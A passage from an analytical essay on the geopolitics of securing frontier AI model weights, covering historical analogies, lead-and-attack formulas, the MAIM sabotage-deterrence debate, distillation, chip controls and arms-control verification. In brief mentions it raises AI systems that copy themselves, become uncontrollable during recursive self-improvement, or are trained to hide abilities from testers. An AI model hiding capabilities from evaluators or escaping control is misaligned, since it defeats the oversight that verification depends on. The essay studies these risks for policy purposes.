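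A state can dislike a powerful neighbor's defenses and still prefer them to the likely alternative. According to Christensen, Chinese analysts would have feared not only a stronger Japanese role in the US-Japan alliance but also the alliance's breakdown, because they thought Japan would rearm without American protection.

Japan later deployed missile defenses. In December 2022, less than 25 years after Christensen's article, it announced that it would also acquire missiles able to strike bases in enemy territory. The Chinese analysts appear to have been partly right about where Japan was heading. But China may have contributed to the change, since Japan justified it by citing the missiles of its neighbors, including China.

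Much of this alarm came from a particular war and island, so it is weak evidence of how China would react to a data center in Texas. But it shows that a rival may judge a defensive measure by which country takes it and what that country might do next.

### Biodefense research

People who defend against germ weapons sometimes have to handle the germs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but lets countries keep small amounts of dangerous agents for protective purposes. Whether a laboratory complies therefore depends heavily on what it intends to do with the agents, which an inspector cannot see.

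On September 4, 2001, the New York Times revealed secret American research that copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a germ arsenal. The newspaper quoted officials as saying that the research "tests the limits" of the convention, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001). In one project, the CIA built a model of a germ bomb that it feared was for sale abroad. The agency had first tried to obtain a real one, and its model had no fuse, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. In another project, the Pentagon assembled a small germ factory in Nevada to see how easily terrorists could do the same.

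The third project concerned a modified strain of anthrax. Russian scientists had reported making one that could defeat their own vaccine, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether it would also defeat the American one. International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001) reports that the Pentagon's intelligence agency was studying whether to develop the strain.

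The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said the convention allowed work that was "purely defensive in nature", according to a transcript published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2001). When a reporter asked whether Russia's work complied too, she said only that the United States had concerns about the spread of such technology. She may have had good reason to treat the two countries differently, since the Soviet Union had secretly run a huge germ weapons program after signing the convention. But a Russian official could have raised the same concern about a secret American laboratory.

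The secrecy made the defensive purpose harder to believe. Members of the convention exchange yearly declarations about their biodefense work, and the United States had left the bomb project out, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Clear Vision*. That summer it had also rejected a draft agreement on inspections. The Times of London reported that some people saw a connection, because signing would have forced the United States to reveal where it did such research. Clarke denied this and said the draft had many other problems, above all that it would make biodefense very hard.

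Earlier experience suggests that openness can help. From 1941 to 1969, the American germ-warfare program studied threats, stockpiled weapons and produced few medical defenses. After President Nixon ended the weapons work, an army medical institute did unclassified research and improved treatments and vaccines, with no secret offensive program alongside it. Still, Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying.

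Foreign governments said little about the 2001 revelations, but the attacks of September 11 drew attention away a week later, so this is weak evidence that they didn't mind. Soon after the attacks, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefense laboratory, though he died before any trial and outside experts questioned how much the scientific evidence proved. If the FBI was right, the main danger from this defensive program came from an insider, and rivals had good reason to want its samples better guarded.

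A frontier model raises a similar problem, because a government that wants to know whether a model can break into networks has to let it try. But limits on quantity don't help with models as they do with anthrax, where a laboratory with a few grams is plainly different from one with tons. A single copy of a model's weights is enough to run thousands of copies.

### Wartime atomic secrecy

The closest parallel to theft protection is the secrecy around the first atomic bomb, because it was meant to keep a capability from rivals. After scientists in Germany discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues in America and elsewhere to stop publishing on it. According to Physics Today (1976), even scientists who worried about the consequences of their discoveries traditionally found secrecy abhorrent. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to withhold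 a measurement of how graphite behaves in a reactor, Fermi lost his temper, but the measurement stayed secret. German physicists gave up on graphite after a misleading measurement of their own. Publishing Fermi's measurement might have corrected them, so the secrecy probably did some good.

The journal Physical Review then agreed to hold back important results. According to an account quoted in *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, a Slashdot post, the policy delayed the paper announcing the discovery of plutonium until months after a plutonium bomb had destroyed Nagasaki.

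In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one. The same clue was available to the public. Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942) called the shortage of scientific news the biggest scientific news of the year, and reported that physicists had stopped exploring the atom and that technical journals had shrunk by as much as half.

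The Soviet government might have started a bomb project without Flyorov's letter. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already called for military work on atomic energy, citing mostly foreign publications that suggested a bomb might be possible. Flyorov later inferred from the end of such publication that somebody was probably making one. Soviet spies were also sending reports from Britain, and intelligence had confirmed Flyorov's suspicion by the time the government recalled him from the front in 1943.

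Secrecy did not keep the design safe either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949, when American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet project a year or two. Washington had overestimated its lead, partly because it didn't know which secrets had been stolen.

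For four years only the United States had the atomic bomb, and Stalin responded with a crash program to build his own. Although the Americans didn't attack him with it, he still blockaded West Berlin in 1948 while they held the monopoly. The monopoly frightened the Soviet Union into racing, but gave the United States less control over events than one might expect.

The parallel with weights is imperfect in two ways. Companies sell access to frontier models, so a rival already knows they exist. It would have to look for subtler signs of secrecy, such as a laboratory that stops publishing results or keeps its best model for its own use. Stolen weights might also be useful sooner than stolen bomb secrets. Fuchs sent descriptions, and the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas a country that steals weights gets the finished model and needs only the means to run it.

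### Capabilities for retaliating and for winning

The nuclear cases suggest that protection tends to reassure rivals when the guarded force can only retaliate and both sides have one, but to alarm them when it preserves one side's ability to win. A good enough missile shield over cities might have preserved that ability, and the secrecy around the bomb did so for a few years. Japan fits this pattern only if one treats its forces and the American ones as a single military. Biodefense barely fits, since germs are of little use for reliable retaliation and foreign governments hardly reacted in public.

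Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and these five are far from a random sample. The United States was involved in all of them, and three are about nuclear weapons. They are also famous, often because they alarmed somebody or became the basis for a theory. Countries also guard jet engines, secret codes and radar-evading materials, and rivals usually respond by spying or by developing their own. Classic articles don't cover those cases, and a broader sample that included them might make strong protection look much less alarming.

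Rivals' complaints are also uncertain evidence. A government may protest against a defense it doesn't fear in order to win a concession or embarrass an opponent. It may also say nothing about a defense it fears and quietly build something in response.

### Which description fits model weights?

The United States and China both have capable models, only months apart. No public evidence suggests that any model could disable either country's nuclear forces, so each could still retaliate against an attack that threatened its survival. Under these conditions, a defender of strong protection can compare model weights to missile submarines. A country that fears losing its model to sabotage might rush to use it in a crisis, but if it knows the model will survive, it can wait, which makes its rival safer.

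Protection against theft might also ease tensions. A developer that expects a rival to steal its next breakthrough gains little by slowing down for safety tests, because the rival could have the same model and might not slow down. Strong security at least lets the developer pause without losing its lead through theft. It also keeps the weights from terrorists, who have no cities or armies that a victim could threaten in return.

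The comparison with Schelling's ideal missile is weakest on the range of possible uses. The missile was reassuring because it was useful only for retaliation, not for starting a war successfully. A frontier model can help its owner strike first, retaliate or do neither. Nobody has found a way to build one that can help only with retaliation, so at best it belongs with the many weapons that Schelling placed between the extremes.

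A critic could argue that hardened silos made the Cold War more stable because both countries had them, whereas theft protection is meant to keep the other country from having the same model. It therefore preserves any existing inequality in capability. Many of its advocates want a decisive American lead, and a rival that believes them will see the protection as closer to the American atomic monopoly than to missile submarines.

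A model's owner can also use it secretly, long before any war. If A could map B's military networks for months while repairing its own, B might discover in a crisis that its options had disappeared. The worst case would be a model that helped A find B's submarines or break into the systems that control B's missiles, because that would destroy B's ability to retaliate, which the reassuring cases depend on. Such a model is still hypothetical, but a Chinese planner ordering submarines that will serve for thirty years can't ignore it, just as Chinese analysts in 1999 couldn't ignore what Japan might build by 2024.

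The critic's comparison is too strong for today's models, because a lead of several months in hacking is nothing like a monopoly on the atomic bomb. The comparison would fit much better if the leader's models began improving too quickly for the rival's models to offset them, or if they threatened the rival's nuclear forces.

The submarine comparison is already fairly good for sabotage protection, provided that both countries have comparable models and neither could use them to disarm the other. Some strategists reject even that comparison and would rather keep AI projects open to sabotage, so that each country can deter the other from pulling ahead. Theft protection is more like the secrecy around the bomb, but a single building can protect against both theft and sabotage. A rival could reasonably be glad that nobody can panic A by cutting the power to its data center. It could also copy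 the building's design for its own laboratories while still trying to steal the model inside.

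## Does stronger protection make a rival more likely to race or to attack?

If country A makes its model too hard to steal, country B can improve its own model, try to disable A's, or accept being behind. Its choice will depend partly on how much the protection prolongs A's lead and how well A's data centers could withstand an attack.

### How much lead theft protection adds

A's effective lead, as in the earlier example, follows a simple formula. Let *L* be A's lead in months without a theft, *d* the lead left after one, and *p* the chance of theft:

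effective lead = (1 − *p*) × *L* + *p* × *d*

Six months is a reasonable value for *L*. In April 2026, Lohn told a commission that advises the US Congress that Chinese models had tended to be about six months behind the leading American ones (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes on the risks of AI, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. The true gap could be longer if American companies keep better models for their own use.

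Suppose B needs two weeks to get a stolen model working, so *d* is half a month. If the chance of theft is 0.6, A's effective lead is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 2.7 months. If better security cuts the chance to 0.1, the effective lead roughly doubles, to 5.45 months. The two weeks and the chances of theft are illustrative, since nobody outside a few intelligence services can say how likely a state is to succeed.

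The same formula suggests that B has more reason to race after A improves its security. If B's own researchers close the six-month gap by one month, the effective lead shrinks by 1 − *p* months. That is 0.4 months before the improvement, when B would probably have stolen the model anyway, and 0.9 months afterward, when it probably couldn't. Each month of B's own progress therefore shortens the lead by more than twice as much as before. B may not be able to race any faster, however, if it is already using all the chips and engineers it can get.

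### When an attack would pay

B might also try to remove A's lead by force. Suppose a successful attack wipes out the whole lead. An attack then pays if

chance of success × effective lead > cost of attacking

The cost covers everything B would suffer as a result, including retaliation, and the formula measures it in months of lead. If the cost is 2, B would accept those consequences only to get rid of a lead longer than two months.

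| A's protection | Chance that an attack succeeds | Effective lead in months | Expected gain from attacking | Does it pay at a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.35 | No |
| Against theft only | 0.5 | 5.45 | 2.73 | Yes |
| Against theft and sabotage | 0.1 | 5.45 | 0.55 | No |

B has reason to attack only when A's laboratory is protected against theft but not against physical attack. While A's security is weak, B may be able to steal the model and has little need for force. Protection against theft makes stealing less likely to succeed but leaves the power lines and cooling systems as fragile as before. With these figures, B does better by attacking once the chance of theft falls below about 36 percent, because A's effective lead then exceeds four months.

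A could avoid this by protecting its data centers against sabotage first. The expected gain from an attack would then fall from 1.35 to 0.27, and adding theft protection later would raise it only to 0.55. This assumes that B looks at A's present lead and doesn't plan ahead.

Some attacks cost much less than 2. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller warns that a rival has little reason not to try a low-cost attack, even if it will almost certainly fail. If B could launch an untraceable cyberattack at a cost of 0.3, B would gain by attacking in every row of the table. Hardening a data center would therefore discourage a missile strike or a commando raid more than it would discourage hackers.

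Mueller also thinks China might not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, spy on the results, and then put the technology to better use than the Americans do. A country with that plan would be foolish to destroy the laboratory it was copying from. Theft protection that made copying impossible would remove this reason for restraint, which the formula doesn't include.

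Nuclear weapons are a strong reason to think the cost of a large, open attack is far above 2. James Fearon, in the same collection, expects that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not let one nuclear power safely invade another whose forces are well prepared. He and his fellow contributors broadly use AGI to mean AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people. If Fearon is right, B can survive being behind in AI, and it would take an enormous risk by attacking to shorten A's lead by a few months. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, and they may believe that falling behind would be fatal.

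### Striking before the vault is finished

The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why two governments may fight even when both would prefer a settlement. In a made-up example, A and B are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, so each can expect 40 from a war. Both would do better if A took 55 and B took 45. But A is growing stronger and will soon have an 80 percent chance of winning. B could then expect only 10 from a war, so A could cut B's share to just over 10. A can promise not to, but nothing would force it to keep the promise, so B may fight now, while its chances are still even.

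For AI, the change in strength could come from a better model or from better protection of the existing one. Once B could neither copy nor disable A's model, nothing would hold A to a promise not to use it against B.

A rival that plans ahead may therefore attack earlier than the table suggests. While A's security is still weak, its effective lead is 2.7 months and an attack isn't worthwhile. But suppose B knows that A will soon finish its locks, and that a successful attack now would prevent the 5.45-month lead A would then have. The chance of success is still 0.5, so the expected gain is 2.73 months. If B waits until the vault is complete, the gain falls to 0.55 months. B would do best to attack before the sabotage protection works, and installing that protection first would help A only if A could finish it quickly. The draft SL5 standard aims to give laboratories the option of this level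 of security by 2028 or 2029, so other governments have had ample notice.

This overstates what one attack could do. A company that lost a data center would still have its researchers and probably a copy of the weights. Mueller notes that crippling the whole American AI industry would take much more than a few limited strikes.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro qualified the theory in *Known Unknowns* (2014). When a state can see its rival starting to build a powerful weapon, it can threaten to attack, and a rival that takes the threat seriously will stop. War is more likely when the weapons program is hard to see, because the rival may hope to finish in secret and the worried state may attack a rival that isn't building anything. Debs and Monteiro applied this to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by claiming that Iraq had weapons it turned out not to have.

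Their argument suggests that secrecy may be the most dangerous part of protecting a laboratory. A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop an outsider from learning roughly what A is doing. But if A also hides its test results, moves its data centers and forbids its staff to publish, B may attack to prevent a breakthrough that hasn't happened. Sarah Kreps similarly thinks, in her own chapter of the collection, that the long period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because governments won't know how far their rivals have got.

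The leader could also launch a preventive attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to others. A leader with strong theft protection has less need to attack, because its rival can't catch up by stealing.

### A proposal to leave laboratories vulnerable

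If building the vault is dangerous, A might leave its AI projects open to sabotage. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a similar approach with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics of the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

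They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces. Rivals couldn't trust a promise not to build such weapons, so they would threaten to sabotage the state's superintelligence project before it succeeded. Rivals would worry most about what Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. This could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one, or produce a system that nobody could control.

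Rivals could carry out the threat to attack because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, the chip industry depends on fragile supply chains, and most laboratories have poor security. A worried state could start by covertly sabotaging a training run and escalate to destroying a data center.

Under MAIM, states would act before the dangerous system existed, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that the risk of losing the project would be enough to discourage A, even if nobody could prove who had sabotaged it.

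A regime like this works only if states can see and reach one another's projects, so it conflicts with the strongest kinds of protection. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. They warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would lead to panic. They would take it as confirmation of hostile intent if a state hardened its projects anyway and refused to negotiate.

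The original proposal also called for keeping weights away from terrorists. SL3 protection, meant to stop criminals and insiders, is compatible with both this aim and MAIM. SL5 protection, at least as the draft standard describes it, conflicts with MAIM because its vetting and sealed networks would keep out thieves and also the spies who might tell B that A had begun a recursion. Sabotage protection conflicts with MAIM even more directly, since it removes the threat on which the regime depends. Limits on outgoing data are easier to reconcile with MAIM, since an informant needs only a few sentences to describe a training run.

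Hendrycks and Khoja also think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. This prediction supports the objection to theft protection, though they give no historical case of it, and Russia would face the same nuclear retaliation as anyone else. Their reasoning matches the middle row of the table, in which theft no longer works but force still might.

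### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because A loses its project whether it gives the project up or B sabotages it. A may as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if A kept going. A would have to spend money on defenses, which would slow its research. B could also push A toward safer methods by reserving its worst threats for the riskiest ones. This is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that states would stop. A delay also gives A time to retaliate or to finish its defenses.

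The RAND researchers called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is itself coercive, so sabotage would be self-defense. Their reply depends on A actually seeking dominance. From outside, a company training a better commercial model would look much the same as one seeking dominance, and its government might see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

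Other critics questioned the timing. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree to act earlier. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford doubted that either China or the United States could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. If they are right, B also has less reason to fear A's protection of its model, because that model will never be far ahead of B's.

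Governments may also struggle to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to follow one another's progress than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could lead to a mistaken attack, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. That is a fair reply to the claim that MAIM created the danger, but it is a weaker defense of MAIM itself, because governments would use sabotage on the basis of the same poor information.

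Mueller is also more comfortable with hardening than Hendrycks and Khoja are. He thinks most measures that protect AI projects against attack give their owner little offensive power, so they should reduce rivals' security less than new weapons would. He also doubts that the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because the industry is large, much of it is duplicated, and private companies own it. But he concedes that a country can't maximize both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures rivals.

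### How weak protection can drive a race

Without protection against theft, a developer that pauses for safety tests can lose its lead to a rival that steals its model. Suppose A has finished a new model and wants to test it for three months before putting it to use. If B steals the weights and skips the tests, it will be using the model two and a half months before A does. If B doesn't steal them, A will still be three months ahead after testing.

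With a 0.6 chance of theft, A's average lead after testing is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2.5, or about minus 0.3 months, which means A would start using its own model slightly later than B. With a 0.1 chance of theft, A could run the tests and still lead by an average of 2.45 months.

The rest of the world also benefits if A does the tests. B's engineers would know less about a stolen model than the people who trained it, and in their hurry they might connect it to military networks without finding its faults. That could cause an accident that neither government wanted.

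Strong protection could also make it easier for both countries to slow down together. Without it, if they agreed to pause, A would have to worry that B had secretly stolen A's latest model and was using it to continue the research. With good theft protection, A would need to watch only B's own laboratories. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about chips and distillation. It argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, in reply to people who say that the United States can't slow down because China would catch up.

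Racing can also cause weak protection. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. A laboratory that expects to be overtaken may put off protective measures that would slow its researchers, and then feel more pressure to hurry because its weights are exposed to theft.

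These arguments make a good case for protecting an existing model but are weaker on how fast A will train the next one. If A's researchers finish a month sooner, A gains 0.4 months of effective lead when theft is likely and 0.9 months when it is unlikely. Stronger protection therefore makes each month of progress more valuable to A, just as it does to B. A government that mainly wanted enough time for safety tests might use its longer lead to slow down, but one that wanted the largest possible lead would have a stronger reason to speed up.

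In a mathematical model by RAND, the decision to speed up is a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and dangers such as losing control of the system or seeing others use it to make weapons. Theft protection would make being first more valuable, because the advantage would last longer, and would reduce the danger of criminals getting the AI model. Both effects could encourage A to go faster. Whether secure laboratories will also be careful therefore depends on what their owners want to do with the extra time.

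### War games and mathematical models

No government has bombed a rival's AI laboratory to stop it from pulling ahead, so researchers have used games to study how people might behave. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one such game, Intelligence Rising, in which typically four teams each play an important actor in the AI race, such as the American or Chinese government or a technology company. From 43 games over four years, the game's developers found that a race between companies usually developed, and that the companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally.

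In the game, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers said they had become more concerned about this over time. The result supports the assumption that a long enough lead can provoke an attack, at least among players. But players don't suffer the consequences of a war they start, and the designers built the game around the possibility that AI would transform the world.

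*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario from a series of RAND exercises about the day after someone develops AGI. Participants had to recommend how the US government should respond. Those who believed AGI would give a large advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought there was, which depended on how they defined AGI. This fits Mueller's view that beliefs about the technology matter more than the technology itself.

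RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China with game theory and reaches a more pessimistic result. Its simplest version is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would be better off cooperating, which would produce the most economic growth, but each one's best choice is to sabotage its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, the possibility of a first strike, or repeated play makes the outcome less stable.

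That last result is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting each punish the other later for cheating. But the model's conclusions follow from the payoffs its author chose. Sabotage protection is meant to make sabotage likely to fail, which would make it less attractive.

These exercises are better evidence about the fear of being left behind than about the effect of security. To measure that effect, a researcher could run the same game many times, giving some leaders secure laboratories and others insecure ones, and count how often the rivals attacked, spied or sped up their own research. If the middle row of the table is right, rivals would attack most often when the leader's laboratory is safe from thieves but easy to sabotage.

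### Chips and copying without theft

Protection against theft adds less to A's lead if B can't do much with a stolen model. Suppose a shortage of chips means B needs three months, instead of two weeks, to run its copy on a useful scale. A's effective lead is then 4.2 months when the chance of theft is 0.6 and 5.7 months when it is 0.1, so protection adds 1.5 months, compared with 2.75 in the original example.

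The shortage also changes the result for preventive attacks. Before A installed the locks, an attack with an even chance of success would gain B 2.1 months. Afterward, it would gain B 2.85 months. Both gains exceed the attack's cost of 2, so B would have reason to attack even without the locks, and an attack would be a response to A's chips as much as to its security.

China has many chips, but fewer than it needs. 80,000 Hours says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's by the end of 2027. Chinese companies have bought more than a million graphics cards that are designed for gaming and other ordinary uses and fall just under the limits in American export rules. Smugglers have also supplied restricted chips. One network relabeled NVIDIA chips with an invented brand name and moved, or tried to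 move, at least $160 million worth.

Renting chips is the largest channel. American rules prevent NVIDIA from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in other countries. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. A thief could also try to run stolen weights on rented chips. The US government could make that harder by restricting rentals, without increasing security at American laboratories.

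SL5 protection for the weights wouldn't stop distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, because a company that sells access to its model has to let customers ask it questions. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. The actual gap is six and a half months, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Some of the difference may instead come from the skill of Chinese engineers, since 80,000 Hours also praises DeepSeek for getting more out of fewer chips.

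If distillation does explain the difference, then stopping it would add about as much to A's effective lead as stopping theft. The following figures again assume that B needs two weeks to use a stolen model:

| Chance of theft | Effective lead with distillation | Effective lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.9 months | 5.5 months |
| 0.1 | 5.9 months | 11.75 months |

If the United States both secured its models better and cut off a rival's access to chips and to those models, this would have a much larger effect than either measure alone, because each closes a route the rival could use if the other were blocked. A rival that might tolerate better security alone could therefore be more alarmed by the combination, and would have good reason to see the security as part of a plan to keep it behind.

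A company can block distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but that makes the weights more attractive to thieves. Lohn gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public when he testified. He said that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, it would have to steal the model. He thinks China's motives for stealing AI used to be limited but have grown as the leading models became useful for hacking. The companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which an intelligence service might want as much as the model.

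### How China has responded

China has publicly objected to American chip controls, saying that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese development. It has sometimes retaliated. In December 2024, the United States banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment.

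China has also tried to become less dependent on American technology. In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of NVIDIA's best chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect the Chinese chip industry. Lohn said in late April that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, China still hadn't bought any. Beijing turned down chips its companies needed, so it was apparently willing to fall further behind for a while to gain more independence later.

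Lohn thinks China is running a different race from the United States, contrary to what Americans assume. American companies compete to build the most capable model, whatever it costs. Chinese companies offer free models that are good enough for many purposes, which spreads their technology and takes customers from American firms. China itself also blocks American AI services. If its leaders care more about how many people use Chinese models than about having the best one, a few extra months of American lead would matter much less to them than the examples here assume, and certainly not enough to justify a war.

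China has answered American restrictions with trade measures, support for its own industry, smuggling and, according to American companies, large-scale distillation. This record is closer to racing than to attacking, although the race is partly for chips and customers.

Chip controls are an imperfect guide to how China would react to better security at American AI laboratories. The controls deprive Chinese companies of products they could otherwise buy, so Beijing can complain about them openly. It could hardly complain that an American company had made its models harder to steal. If better security did alarm Chinese leaders, the first sign would probably be more spying or more money for Chinese laboratories, but both are already increasing for other reasons.

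## What could make the protection of model weights less threatening?

A government may want its companies' models well guarded without frightening other governments. It could guard the weights against criminals but not against other states, promise not to use the models in certain ways, or let foreign inspectors check what it does with them. It could also share some of the benefits, hand the weights to an international body, or publish them. Most of these measures would take away part of the advantage that made the weights worth guarding.

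### Keeping out criminals but not states

Suppose A protects its weights at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and deliberately stops there. B's intelligence service could probably still steal the model, so B would have less reason to fear being shut out. This weakens the objection's premise that protection keeps the weights from B, but only by leaving them open to theft by B. In the earlier example of a six-month gap, A would give up about half the effective lead that stronger protection could provide.

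It is also hard to block criminals without blocking states, because protection stops anyone who lacks the skill to get past it, whoever employs them. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, so A couldn't be sure it had left B a way in. Criminals are also getting better. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) warned that AI could make less-skilled hackers more productive. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A would have to keep strengthening its protection just to keep criminals out, and each improvement would shut out more intelligence services as well.

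B would have no good way to check whether A was holding back. If A announced that it was stopping at SL3 and secretly went further, B would find out only when its attempts to steal the weights began to fail.

American policy is moving the other way. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, including those whose theft would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The declaration doesn't name China, but China's foreign ministry objected the next day to "exclusive groupings," according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026) in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to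 the Chinese government. It is hard to imagine any signatory telling voters that it had left foreign spies a way to steal model weights.

More practically, A could help B keep criminals out of B's own laboratories. RAND has already published its SL3 checklist, so a Chinese company could use it. If B cut its yearly risk of a leak from 5 percent, as in the earlier illustration, to 1 percent, the yearly risk of a leak from either holder would fall from almost 10 percent to about 6 percent. A would lose nothing, but B would fear A as much as before.

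### Red lines and limits on weapons

A could keep its weights secure and promise not to use the model for certain kinds of attack. If B could believe the promise, it would weaken the premise that the weights give their owner a means of attack.

Hickey looks for lessons in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. He thinks the treaty was possible because both governments considered these missiles destabilizing and each was fairly confident it could recognize the other's. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched crews destroy the weapons. They learned enough to check compliance without learning many other secrets.

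Even missiles could be hard to tell apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. They looked alike from outside but carried different warheads, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the closed canister, a test that experts on both sides could accept. No comparable test exists for AI models, because researchers who study their inner workings can't yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

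Hickey suggests red lines against especially dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself. To check that countries respect these lines, he proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Under the digital version, each country would let others, probably allies at first, test what its models can do.

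Testers can question a model without getting its weights, so testing gives away little when the model is already on sale. Testing is harder to arrange for military models. Hickey points out that a government might refuse to share a test result showing that its model could track mobile nuclear launchers, although a rival would most want to know about that ability. A could also show B a weaker model, or train the model to hide an ability from the testers.

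He is more hopeful about limiting the weapons that models control. Missiles and drones take time to build and leave physical evidence, so limiting their numbers would restore some of the slowness and visibility that made non-offensive defense reassuring. But inspectors would have trouble confirming which model a weapon was running, since its owner could change the software after they left.

How much a weapons limit would help depends on how much of the danger comes from weapons. In the earlier example, A's model raises A's offense from 60 to 120, which exceeds B's defense of 110. Suppose 40 of the added 60 come from drones and missiles and 20 from hacking. A limit that halved the contribution from weapons would cut A's offense to 100, and B would be safe. If instead 20 came from weapons and 40 from hacking, the same limit would cut A's offense only to 110, which equals B's defense. Present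 models seem closer to the second case, and a limit on hacking could not be verified by counting equipment, as a limit on missiles can be by counting launchers.

A limit can also leave a country less free to respond to countries that never signed it. The INF Treaty restricted American missiles but not Chinese ones, which became one of Washington's reasons for leaving. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. By then the treaty had removed a whole class of missiles from Europe for about three decades, which is a good record for an agreement between enemies. But inspections had ended in 2001, and the dispute over the Russian missile suggests that limits need continued checking.

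### Checking how a country uses its chips

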